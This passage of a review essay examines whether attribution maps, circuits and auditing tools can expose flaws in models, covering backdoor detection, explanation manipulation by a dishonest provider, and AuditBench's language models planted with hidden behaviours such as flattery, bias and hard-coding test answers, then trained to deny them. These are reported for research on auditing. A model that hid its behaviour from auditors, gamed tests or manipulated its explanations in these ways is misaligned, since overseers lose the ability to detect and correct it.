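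Adversarial training did badly in Chen and colleagues' study, often worse than no defence, but was clearly the best method in the KIT study. This is probably because the two groups trained on different attacks. Chen and colleagues used a fast version of adversarial training whose perturbations scramble the ranking, while Hahnemann and colleagues' successful versions used perturbations that try to change the prediction. The KIT explanation-aware methods also mostly failed when their training attacks left predictions unchanged. This explanation remains a guess, because the studies also used different attribution methods (plain gradients in one, GradCAM in the other).

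### Whether robust explanations tend to be faithful

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that robust explanations are more likely to be faithful. They want explanations to reveal faulty reasoning behind outputs that look fine. Without robustness, they argue, several different explanations can fit the same behaviour, and an evaluator who picks one may be reporting noise. An explanation that stays the same across runs and perturbations, and still holds on unfamiliar data, is more likely to describe the process that causes the behaviour. If robust explanations are generally faithful, different methods should also agree on some points, and evaluators can use those shared findings to decide what to test next.

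Their example is a translation system that has to choose a gender for "the doctor" in Spanish. In a toy training set where all the men are doctors and all the doctors are men, one neuron triggers the masculine form. An evaluator might read it as a "doctor" neuron, which would mean the system is biased, or as a "male" neuron, which would not. Both readings fit the training data perfectly. Only new cases, such as a sentence about a male nurse, can distinguish them.

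Part of this argument is sound. An explanation that flips under imperceptible noise can't be a reliable account of how the model treats that kind of input. For gradients, there is even a proof that links the two properties. If a model's gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then for any change $I$ to the input

$$\big|f(x)-f(x-I)-I^{T}\nabla f(x)\big|\le \tfrac{L}{2}\|I\|^2$$

The left side is the gradient's error in predicting the output. Reducing $L$ therefore lowers the limits on both this error and how far the map can move. Similarly, Yeh and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network for handwritten digits had lower max-sensitivity and lower infidelity for every attribution method they tried. Infidelity also falls when a network's outputs vary less, so this result may overstate the gain. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) also notes that robustness and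 faithfulness need not conflict.

But the inequality applies only to the exact gradient of a gently curved model. It gives no reason to trust other stable maps, such as the fixed border that Heo and colleagues trained their networks to highlight. *Directly Optimizing Explanations for Desired Properties* (2024) reviews earlier work on desired properties of explanations and concludes that they are in tension more often than they support each other, citing Tan and Tian's trade-off as an example.

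Lee and colleagues concede much of this. They call reproducibility "necessary but not sufficient", because both readings of the neuron are reproducible and only testing their different predictions on new cases can settle which is right. Their idea of robustness is also far more demanding than the one in the training experiments. Showing that a map stays stable when each pixel value changes by 8 does not establish that it holds when profession and gender are no longer correlated.

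Robustness can therefore help an auditor reject an explanation but can't confirm one, so the auditor still needs a test in which competing accounts of the model predict different results.

### A defence for the party that trains

All these methods change the network's weights, so only someone who trains the model can use them. If an auditor fine-tuned a lender's model with TRADES, the attribution maps would be steadier, but they would describe the fine-tuned model instead of the one that rejected applicants. An auditor who needs to explain past decisions has to examine the original model, even with access to its weights and training data.

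An auditor or regulator could require robust training before deployment, if the loss of accuracy is acceptable. To check that the provider did this training well, they would have to attack the finished model, and the attacks in these studies need the model's gradients. The check is much harder if the provider allows only queries.

The requirement would protect against outsiders who alter inputs, the only threat these experiments tested. A dishonest provider controls the training loss and could add Heo and colleagues' fooling term to the adversarial term. If the combination worked, the model would resist outside attacks and show the same false map on every file, clean or attacked, and this consistency would make the map look more trustworthy.

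## Controlled tests of whether attributions tell different models apart

To test whether attributions can distinguish two models, researchers need models whose reasoning differs in a known way. They usually train some networks normally and others with a planted difference, such as reliance on the hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. Then they give both groups the same images and compare the attributions.

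### Destroying the network

A crude test is whether attributions distinguish a working network from a broken one. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and checked whether its saliency maps changed. In the cascading version, they randomised the weights progressively from the output back towards the input, which took 17 steps on the ImageNet classifier Inception v3. In a separate test, they trained a network on shuffled labels. It memorised more than 95% of them, but a network trained this way learns nothing about what the images show and can only guess on new ones.

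Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed in both tests, and the researchers counted both methods as passing. Randomizing the model's weights hardly changed the maps from guided backpropagation. This method computes a gradient but discards the negative values at every ReLU on the way back to the input, which gives crisp outlines that people tend to like. The outlines look much like the output of an edge detector, a standard image filter that uses no model.

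Adebayo and colleagues explain the outlines with a one-layer network that slides a random 3-by-3 filter over the image and adds up the responses. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. The pattern of active units is the same throughout a plain stretch of sky, so the gradient is too. The pattern changes at an edge, so the edge shows up on the map even though the network is untrained.

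After randomisation, integrated gradients maps still looked like the originals, and the absolute sizes of the scores had a similar ranking. But the signs were scrambled, so the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The maps still looked similar because the method multiplies gradients by each pixel's difference from the baseline. The black background behind a white digit therefore scores zero whatever the network does, which leaves the digit's shape visible.

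Whether GradCAM passes also depends on the similarity measure. By structural similarity, its Inception maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of guided backpropagation, which failed the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that results depend on how the experimenter randomises the weights.

Passing the test is weak evidence because a method that returned random noise would also pass. Auditors also rarely have to decide whether a network has learned anything, since that can be seen from its accuracy.

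### Whether the test blames the method for the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the failures may come from the images. An ordinary picture of a digit contains only the digit, so a trained network should rely on it and a random network's filters will also respond to it. Two similar maps may therefore both be accurate.

They treat the task as a confounder, because it determines both what the network learns and which images it sees. Their corrected measure compares the trained network $f_t$ for each task $t$ with the random network $f'$, and weights the tasks by how likely each is to have produced the image $x$:

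$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t\big(\Phi(f_t,x)-\Phi(f',x)\big)\Pr(t\mid x)$$

They deleted half of some digits and trained a network to say whether anything was missing, a task where the right map differs from the obvious one. The guided backpropagation maps for this network looked quite different from those for a random network. In a second experiment, they added a rectangle or circle to some digits, then trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Each network's maps highlighted the object it was trained to name.

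A third experiment placed two ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, with a label that depended on only one of them. After fine-tuning, the maps highlighted only the espresso. Maps from a random network and from a network that had not been fine-tuned highlighted both photographs.

This counters the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model. But the evidence consists of example maps, and the corrected measure is lenient because a method can pass by reacting on a single artificial task. An auditor needs the method to react on the task the model performs. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a carefully run test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones, and they suggest choosing methods for each task.

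### Why some maps ignore the later layers

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, traced the failures to how the methods calculate their maps. They studied methods that send a relevance score back through the network under modified rules, including guided backpropagation and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation. All except DeepLIFT produced maps nearly independent of the network's later layers.

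Under many of these rules, each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. If $r$ is the signal at the output, the map is

$$\Phi=Z_1Z_2\cdots Z_L\,r$$

As the chain gets longer, the product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, $c\,\gamma^{T}$. The map is then $c\,(\gamma^{T}r)$, which always has the pattern $c$. The later layers and the chosen class can only make the map brighter or dimmer.

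A two-feature example shows how quickly this happens. Suppose four layers in a row use the same matrix, and the explanations for "cat" and "dog" start from opposite signals:

$$Z=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.4\\0.3&0.6\end{pmatrix},\qquad Z^4\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.575\\0.425\end{pmatrix},\qquad Z^4\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.567\\0.433\end{pmatrix}$$

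The two maps are now almost the same. The signals need not merge if the matrices have negative entries. A rotation, for example, keeps perpendicular signals perpendicular through any number of layers. DeepLIFT avoids this merging because it tracks both negative and positive contributions.

An auditor can therefore learn very little from the maps' stability. A lender could retrain the last layers of a model to weigh the same inputs quite differently, and the map would barely change. The stability doesn't protect against manipulation either, because a provider can still change the map by retraining the early layers.

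This also fits Yona and Greenfeld's results. They designed tasks for which the early layers of a trained network would differ from those of a random one, which are the differences guided backpropagation can show.

A footnote in Sixt and colleagues' paper, however, reports a bug in the 2018 study's code for guided backpropagation, so the total lack of change in that study was probably exaggerated. "Relevance propagation" also covers many rules, so an auditor has to know which one produced a map. One common variant equals the gradient multiplied by the input on ReLU networks without bias terms, so it doesn't have this problem. In the certification study by Anani and colleagues, relevance propagation mostly picked the correct one of four photographs for a given class, which a map that didn't depend on the output could hardly do.

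*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) notes that the affected methods have nevertheless helped researchers find spurious correlations. It interprets their maps as showing the input information a network uses, rather than scoring how much each pixel matters. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey still listed failed sanity checks as the typical fault of modified backpropagation rules.

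### Twenty-four faulty networks

Real audits concern networks that work well and have something wrong with them. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, collected 24 such networks, all versions of the image classifier ResNet-50. For comparison they trained 12 normal ones, $g_1,\dots,g_{12}$, which differed only in their random seed. Each map gets an anomaly score:

$$A(f,x)=\frac{\text{average of } d\big(\Phi(f,x),\Phi(g_i,x)\big)\text{ over } i}{\text{average of } d\big(\Phi(g_i,x),\Phi(g_j,x)\big)\text{ over pairs } i<j}$$

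Here $d$ is a separate neural network's estimate of how different two images look to people. Dividing by the normal networks' variation fixes a weakness of the randomisation tests, because a method that returned noise would now score about 1 for every network. A method detects a faulty network if that network's average score over 50 ImageNet photographs is higher than that of every normal network.

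The table gives the number of networks each method detected. Caricatures are synthetic images that exaggerate what a layer responds to, and they are not attributions.

| Planted difference | Networks | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients | GradCAM | Caricatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Adversarial training | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Training on stylised images | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
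| Backdoor | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Spurious cue (class number printed on the image) | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Training on blurred faces | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One class missing from training | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the networks in the first three rows had noticeably lost accuracy, so an auditor could suspect them without a heatmap. Each attribution method caught between four and six of the 14 networks in the other rows. One of those, trained with the class number on every image, had also lost a lot of accuracy.

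A thirteenth normal network would score higher than the other twelve by chance about once in thirteen tries, so integrated gradients' detection of one backdoor in six is weak evidence. Its detection of all four spurious cues is more convincing, and that result held when Denain and Steinhardt measured distance with two other networks. Other results changed, such as guided backpropagation's count of detected backdoors, which fell from four to one with one alternative network and rose to five with the other. Denain and Steinhardt call their results robust to the choice of network, which is fair for the overall pattern but not for the ranking of methods.

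The 50 photographs contained no backdoor triggers. If a backdoored network processes them as a normal one would, an accurate map should look normal too, so missing a backdoored network doesn't always mean the map failed.

In the second half of the study, the researchers took 40 images on which a faulty network behaves unusually and 40 on which it doesn't, and measured how often a random image from the first group had a higher anomaly score than a random image from the second. Random guessing would score 50%. On images with the trigger, all four attribution methods (the fourth combines guided backpropagation with GradCAM) scored between 94% and 100%. Integrated gradients scored at least 94% on each of the six backdoors, though it had missed five of them on ordinary photographs.

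So the attributions expose a backdoor to someone who already has the trigger, which an auditor usually doesn't. The provider who planted the backdoor has no reason to include a triggered image in the sample files.

Most methods stayed close to guessing on the missing-class networks, even with pictures from the missing class. This failure is harder to excuse, because a network that has never seen a backpack must treat a picture of one differently from a network that has. GradCAM did best, with 81% for a breed of spaniel but only 58% and 59% for the other two classes. Integrated gradients reached 77% to 85% on the three networks trained with a spurious cue on some of the images, but fell to 42% on the network trained with the cue on all of them, which should have been the easiest. The researchers found this surprising and don't explain it.

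The tests were easy by design. The normal networks were nearly identical, whereas two honest lenders' models might differ in design and training data as well as in seed. More variation among the normal models would make a faulty one harder to spot. The tests also count adversarially trained networks as anomalous, yet a regulator might require that training. An auditor would then need normal models trained the same way for comparison, or the maps would make every robust model look suspect.

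### A cue that nobody has mentioned

The X-ray tag comes from Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knees and recognise dog breeds. In the altered training sets, one class always came with a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as spurious if adding the cue to other images switched its prediction to that class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10% of the time. This check establishes that training produced the intended difference between the networks.

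They then compared maps by structural similarity, in three ways:

- Known cue: does a spurious network's map of a tagged image resemble a map that highlights only the tag?
- Cause for concern: how similar are the two networks' maps of an image without the tag? A high value means that nothing would alert an auditor who doesn't know about the tag.
- False alarm: how similar are the two networks' maps of an image with the tag? A variant compares the normal network's map with the tag-only map.

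The next table gives similarity to the tag-only map, first for a network that uses the tag and then for one that ignores it.

| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

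The gaps are small, and for gradients on dogs the order is reversed, with the map suggesting more reliance on the tag for the network that ignores it. An auditor who saw such a map could easily accuse an honest provider. Tags have sharp edges, which many of these methods highlight whether or not the network uses them. With a blurred background instead of a tag, all the methods performed poorly even when the researchers knew what to look for.

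The evidence on unknown cues is less clear than the paper's title suggests. On untagged images, the similarity between a spurious network's maps and a normal network's was 0.64 to 0.75 for guided backpropagation, but only 0.32 to 0.42 for the other three methods. Adebayo and colleagues describe values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, and by that standard most of these maps differed between the two networks. But the paper doesn't compare normal networks with different seeds, as Denain and Steinhardt did. Two such networks might also have a similarity of 0.37, in which case the difference would not be evidence of the tag's influence.

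The paper also reports a study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They saw the dog classifier's predictions, usually with some kind of explanation, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it for use. Some were warned that spurious cues were possible. Without explanations, people who weren't warned gave both the normal and the spurious network a median rating of 4. With SmoothGrad maps, the median was 4 for the normal network and 3 for the spurious one, whether or not people were warned.

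People didn't reject the spurious network when shown the maps, so the researchers conclude that the maps were ineffective. A hospital would want a clear rejection. Still, the maps made people a little more doubtful of that network, and the paper reports the lower rating in the unwarned group as statistically significant. Only one kind of explanation led people to reject the network, with a median rating of 2. It tests for concepts that the user names in advance, so it works only for people who have been told what to look for.

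### A classifier that reads heatmaps

People may be poor at reading heatmaps. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) replaced the person with a classifier trained to predict from a single explanation whether it came from a spurious network.

For each cue, the experiment used 100 spurious and 100 normal networks, all trained to recognise simple shapes. The classifier was trained on labelled integrated-gradients heatmaps from 70 networks of each kind, then tested on heatmaps from the other 30 of each kind, made with new images. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

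| Cue | dSprites (flat shapes) | 3dshapes (rendered scenes) |
|---|---|---|
| Small square | 80% | 100% |
| Vertical stripe | 83% | 99.6% |
| Noise over the whole image | 72% | 98.7% |

These figures are for single heatmaps. If a classifier is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 25 heatmaps would be right more than 99.9% of the time. Errors on heatmaps from the same network probably aren't independent, so the real gain would be smaller. Still, an auditor with hundreds of files has much more evidence than a single heatmap provides.

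The score has a basis in information theory. The best possible classifier has an average loss of $1-D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ bits, where $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two groups of explanations, which is 0 when the groups are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Cardozo and colleagues found that real classifiers did worse than this, so they report accuracy instead. A better classifier might therefore find more information in the maps than their accuracies indicate.

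They also object to the similarity measures in the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues, and built artificial explainers to show the problem. One that returned pure noise had a cause-for-concern score of 0.996, higher than an ideal explainer's. Their own classifier got 51% on the noise. The objection is sound, but the 0.996 is strange because Adebayo and colleagues measured a similarity of almost zero between random images. The two groups probably scaled their maps differently before computing the same index, which is another reason not to compare such numbers across papers.

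The classifier could often identify a spurious network even when the image didn't contain the cue. On dSprites images without the cue, it was right 84% to 90% of the time for the affected class and 59% to 69% of the time for other classes. On 3dshapes images of other classes without the cue, it was right at least 98% of the time. Cardozo and colleagues found nothing in those 3dshapes heatmaps that a person could use.

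That is their own judgement, since they tested no people. But it agrees with the experiment by Yeh and colleagues, in which 16 people did no better than guessing with integrated gradients and two other standard methods.

The classifier also scored near-perfectly on unrelated images, although an ideal heatmap, as the researchers define it, would look the same for both kinds of network when neither the cue nor the affected class is present. The classifier must therefore be using something other than the cue or the class, perhaps a side effect of training on altered images that has little to do with how the network processes a given image. Such a side effect could be useful for detection without explaining any decision.

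The paper's title refers to "unknown" spurious correlations, which overstates the result. The classifier learned from 140 labelled networks, all with the same cue as the networks in the test. An auditor who could assemble that collection would already know what to look for. The experiment shows that integrated gradients carries information about the planted difference, but it doesn't show whether a classifier trained on stripes would detect a hospital tag.

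### The same decision for different reasons

Honest lenders also build different models for the same task. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained five common types of model on 24 tabular datasets: XGBoost, two similar boosting methods, random forests and logistic regression. Thackshanaramana then compared SHAP rankings between pairs of models, using only the test cases where all five predicted the same class, about 68% of the total.

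Of the 93,510 comparisons, 35.4% had a rank correlation below 0.5. The correlation averaged 0.676 between two tree-based models but only 0.415 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. In 76.8% of pairs, at least one of the top three features differed, though this measure is strict, since a swap between third and fourth place counts as a difference.

The study took 200 people from an income dataset for whom XGBoost and logistic regression made the same prediction. The attributions consistently ranked marital status, relationship and occupation highest for XGBoost, and education, sex and age highest for logistic regression. A fairness auditor would ask about sex discrimination after seeing the logistic regression list, but might not after seeing the XGBoost one.

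One can read this as instability. The paper calls it an "explanation lottery", which is a reasonable description for the person receiving the decision. They get the same answer from either model, but the reasons they're given depend on which software the lender happened to buy.

The disagreement can also be read as evidence of discriminative sensitivity. Logistic regression adds up a weighted term for each feature, while trees can let the effect of one feature depend on another. Two such models are different functions, and an attribution that gave them the same ranking would hide the difference. The study's control supports this reading, because it suggests that very little of the disagreement is sampling noise. Running SHAP repeatedly on the same model produced a variance of 0 for trees and 0.007 for logistic regression, compared with 0.145 between models.

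"Identical predictions" here also means only that the models gave the same class label on cases selected for agreement. One model could estimate an applicant's risk at 55% and another at 95%, and both would reject the applicant. On the remaining 32% of cases, at least one model gave a different label. The models therefore don't give the same outputs on all realistic data, so the study can't show that SHAP lacks model-change stability.

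Some of the gap between trees and logistic regression may also come from the choice of explainer. The study used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for logistic regression, and these can treat an absent feature differently. When LIME was used for every model, on five datasets, the gap was 0.078 instead of 0.261. The drop could come from removing that mismatch, but Thackshanaramana attributes it to LIME's linear approximations, which make all models look more linear.

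The paper's central experiment is less informative than Thackshanaramana claims. With the data split held fixed, two XGBoost models with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, compared with 0.369 for XGBoost and logistic regression. Thackshanaramana concludes that training randomness explains none of the disagreement. But XGBoost uses no randomness at its default settings, so the two XGBoost models were probably identical. Where training is random, as in neural networks, 34.4% of pairs of the same type had a correlation below 0.5. This is close to the overall rate and consistent with the instability under retraining that underlies the Attribution Impossibility theorem.

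The study proposes a reliability score for each case, which is the average rank correlation among several models that make the same prediction. When the score was above 0.7, an additional model agreed with the explanation 89% of the time, and when it was below 0.5, only 34% of the time. An applicant can learn from the score how much their reasons depend on the choice of model, but an auditor can't learn from it whether the reasons given for the deployed model are right. If logistic regression uses sex, its attribution to sex is correct however many tree models disagree, and the auditor can confirm this by changing that field and checking whether the model's output changes.

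### No attacker in the experiment

Denain and Steinhardt, Adebayo and colleagues (in both studies), Cardozo and colleagues, and Thackshanaramana measured how well attributions separate models whose makers weren't trying to manipulate the maps. Heo and colleagues measured how far a provider can change a map, but not how well the method separated unmanipulated models beforehand. None of these studies measures both properties on the same models, and their results can't be combined because the networks, images and measures of difference varied between studies.

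Cardozo and colleagues' collection of networks could be used for a combined test. An experimenter could fine-tune half of the spurious networks with a fooling term that makes their heatmaps more like those of the normal ones, check that their predictions and their reliance on the cue persist, and run the classifier again. If its accuracy fell to 50%, the experimenter would then retrain it with some manipulated networks among its examples. If its accuracy recovered, that would mean the manipulation had left traces of its own in the heatmaps.

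## Tests on internal circuits, learned features and language models

A heatmap relates a model's input to its output without showing the computation in between, so two networks that work very differently inside can have the same heatmap.

Often that is harmless. But a backdoor that stays inactive on ordinary files may not show up in the heatmaps for those files. An auditor who could inspect the part of the network that responds to the trigger might find the backdoor without seeing the trigger.

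Language models provide another reason to examine a model's internals. A heatmap over the words of one prompt can't easily show whether a model favours a particular country in policy discussions, because that is a tendency across many prompts.

Much of this work uses circuits, which are subnetworks that account for a particular behaviour, or sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activations into features that people can name. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found that small changes to an input can alter a sparse autoencoder's readings (*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*).

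### Passing a faithfulness test by another route

In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) asked whether an attribution map can pass a faithfulness test without reflecting how the network reached its original prediction. They used the insertion test, the reverse of a deletion test. It starts from a blank image, restores pixels in order of their attribution scores and averages the network's probability for the original class as the pixels return.

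Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO) optimises this score directly. It searches for the 10% of an image that most raises the class score, then for a 30% that includes it, and so on up to 90%. It then averages the five masks to produce the attribution map. On 3,000 ImageNet photographs, EQO scored 0.729 with the network VGG16 and 0.849 with ResNet50, while the best established method scored 0.487 and 0.566 respectively.

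To see which internal features produced those scores, Zhang and McMillan returned to the unaltered photograph and switched off channels near the end of the network. Each time they chose the channel that hurt the prediction most, stopping when the class probability had halved. They then repeated the insertion test with those channels off. EQO kept 79% of its score on VGG16 and 82% on ResNet50, while the established methods in this comparison kept only 36% to 46%. Switching off the same number of random channels barely changed any method's score.

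They call this pathway rerouting. The model still assigns the partly restored images to the right class, but largely through features it didn't depend on for the original photograph. EQO could make convolutional networks predict a requested class from an all-black image in at least 93% of attempts. A black image contains no evidence of any class, so the pattern of the mask must have caused the prediction.

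Some of the surviving score may instead come from EQO pushing the class score as high as it can, since a network that starts out far more confident than necessary can lose important channels and stay confident. The comparison of activations is also less clear than the paper suggests. The activations under integrated gradients differed more in direction from the original than those under EQO did (a cosine similarity of 0.26 against 0.34 on VGG16). On a vision transformer, masking patches instead of channels didn't separate EQO from two established methods.

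The black-image result is hard to explain away, though. It matters for audits because a provider who knows which faithfulness test the auditor will run, and can choose the attribution method, could choose one tuned to that test. A second test would help, since EQO had the worst deletion scores of any method on ImageNet, meaning that removing its top pixels lowered the prediction unusually slowly.

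Zhang and McMillan also propose a fix called ClipGrad, which blocks any step in EQO's mask search that would move an internal activation further from its value on the original image. The stricter version still beat the established methods on insertion, scoring 0.512 and 0.590, and kept only 36% and 42% of its score without the important channels. It almost never produced a class from a black image.

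### Circuits that survive a change of examples

Researchers usually find a circuit by collecting examples of a concept, such as photographs of crocodiles, scoring each part of the network on them and keeping the parts that score highest. Swapping a few photographs can change the resulting circuit. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by applying randomized smoothing to the set of examples instead of a single image.

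The procedure deletes each example with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, runs the discovery method on the remaining examples, and repeats this 1,000 times. It labels a component "in" if more than a share $\tau$ of the runs include it, and "out" if more than $\tau$ exclude it. Otherwise it abstains and leaves the component out of the final circuit.

With their usual image settings, $p_{\text{del}}=0.6$ and $\tau=0.95$. If someone swaps one photograph, 60% of the runs would have deleted it anyway, so the swap can change at most 40% of the votes. A neuron with 95% of the votes keeps at least 55%. For $r$ changes, a share $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$ of the runs is unaffected, and the neuron keeps its majority as long as $r$ is no larger than

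$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}}\right\rfloor$$

These settings give a radius of one added, removed or replaced example. Larger sets of examples gave radii of up to 59.

Their theorem states that the certified decision itself stays the same, which is more than this arithmetic supports. The arithmetic guarantees only that a certified component can't go from "in" to "out", or the reverse. Suppose a discovery method keeps a neuron unless one odd photograph is present. Without that photograph, every run votes to keep the neuron. If someone swaps the photograph in and 40% of the runs contain it, the neuron's share drops to 60%. That is still a majority but below the 95% threshold, so a fresh certification would abstain.

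By reusing computations, Anani and colleagues did 1,000 runs with about 2.4 times the computation of one. They tested ordinary-sized image networks and the small language model GPT-2. On three language tasks, the certified circuits matched the accuracy of the uncertified ones with 38% to 75% fewer connections.

The image results are a poor guide to faithfulness, although they look even better. On ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, the full ResNet-101 network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%. An auditor who wants to know why the network got those pictures wrong needs a circuit that gets them wrong too. The score also counts only pictures of the circuit's own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%.

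For the class "digital watch", the certified neurons responded to watch faces, while many of the neurons on which the method abstained responded to hands and wrists. Anani and colleagues count this as removing spurious cues. But if the network does rely on wrists to recognise watches, an auditor needs to know that, and the list of abstentions may be more useful than the stable circuit, which leaves those neurons out.

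### Circuits that match the model over a whole region

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, certify something closer to faithfulness. They require the circuit's output to stay within a tolerance $\delta$ of the full network's output for every input in a region, such as all images within a small distance of some given photographs:

$$\|f_C(z)-f_G(z)\|\le\delta\quad\text{for every } z \text{ in the region}$$

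Here $f_G$ is the full network and $f_C$ is the circuit, with everything outside it set to fixed values. The method checks this condition by placing a copy of the circuit next to the network, feeding both the same input, and using a verification program to try to prove that their outputs never differ by more than $\delta$. The search starts with the whole network and tries removing one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the proof still succeeds.

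The table compares this with a standard search that checks only sampled inputs. "Holds throughout" is the share of circuits that match the network over the whole region.

| Dataset | Holds throughout: sampled / proved | Components: sampled / proved | Time: sampled / proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% / 100% | 16.5 / 19.2 | 0.23 s / 50 min |
| MNIST | 19.2% / 100% | 12.6 / 15.8 | 0.31 s / 10 min |
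| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% / 100% | 28.9 / 29.6 | 0.11 s / 17 min |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 9.5% / 100% | 5.8 / 6.8 | 0.01 s / 3 min |

The 100% figure is guaranteed by design. The figures for the sampled circuits are more informative because they show how often a circuit that fits the tested images fails on some input very close to them. Including a few more components prevented these failures.

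Hadad and colleagues also certify circuits against changes in the values that stand in for the rest of the network. Researchers often set these values to zeros or averages, but circuits found that way held over the full range of possible values only 33% to 63% of the time. Certifying a circuit over that range took up to 90 minutes. Verification programs can't yet handle the largest models, and all the networks in these experiments are small image models.

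Different circuits can match a network perfectly and still suggest different explanations. The paper has a toy network with two yes-or-no inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, whose output always equals $x_2$. One component copies $x_2$. A second computes $x_1$, a third computes whether exactly one of the inputs is true, and combining those two also gives $x_2$. The first component alone and the other two together are both circuits that match the network on every input. If $x_1$ were an applicant's sex, the two-component circuit would suggest that the network uses it, and the one-component circuit that it doesn't. The researchers prefer the smallest circuit, which here ignores $x_1$, but the network still contains the other two components.

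Certified Circuits covers changes to the examples and scales to standard networks, but it doesn't prove that the circuit behaves like the model. The verification method proves this for one small region at a time. Neither certificate offers a way to compare two separately trained models, whose neurons have no natural correspondence.

### Fifty-six language models with planted behaviours

For larger language models, the evidence comes from audits of models with a planted behaviour, similar to the image classifiers with planted differences. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, each with one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, appear in almost every reply. Others are narrower, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic, or slightly favouring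 Russia's interests in policy discussions.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to admit to it. They call this adversarial training, but it doesn't involve attacked images, as the earlier training experiments did. The milder version trains on replies from which another model has removed any admission. The stronger version, KTO, also penalises the original replies that contained one.

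In their March 2026 summary of the work, Sheshadri and colleagues report that the models trained on conversations admitted to their behaviour on about 9% of test prompts before this second stage and about 1% after KTO. For the models trained on documents, the rate fell from about 51% to about 2%.

The auditor is a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the target and gets at most one additional tool in each experiment. At the end it submits ten guesses, and another model judges whether any is right. The researchers ran this audit 16 times for every target and tool. The table gives the overall success rates for chat alone and for four of the tools.

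| Tool | What it does | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Text completion | The target continues raw text, with no chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling | The target writes the user's side of the conversation | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | The auditor chooses the first words of the target's reply | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | A fixed vector, added to the activations, pushes the target towards honest replies | 22.3% |

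Text completion, user sampling and prefilling are black-box tools, which need no access to the model's internals. In the versions reported in the table, a helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time. Without the helper, the three tools did no better than chat alone.

White-box tools, which read or change a model's internals, helped on the easier targets. On models trained on documents, with the milder training against admissions, success averaged 46.9% with the five white-box tools and 40.2% with chat alone. On models trained with KTO, the white-box tools lowered success by almost four percentage points. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any group of models.

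The target's training mattered as much as the tool. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, which had been trained on conversations and then with KTO. No tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest group.

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the auditing agent, by checking whether its output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Good results in these tests often didn't carry over to the audits, a problem they call the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the agent didn't use the tool at all, as in two-thirds of the runs that offered basic text completion. Honesty steering made targets admit to faults they didn't have, so the agent wasted time on false leads.

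The agent could also fail to interpret good evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming tasks by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder listed a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent still asked generic questions about puzzles and coding. It did better with a model that argues against AI regulation. The features pointed to AI governance, and the agent found the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone and 15 of 16 using text completion with the helper.

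These success rates are hard to apply to a real audit for two reasons. An agent with ten guesses can be wrong nine times and still succeed. And every target has a planted behaviour, so the results don't measure how often the agent would report one in a normal model.

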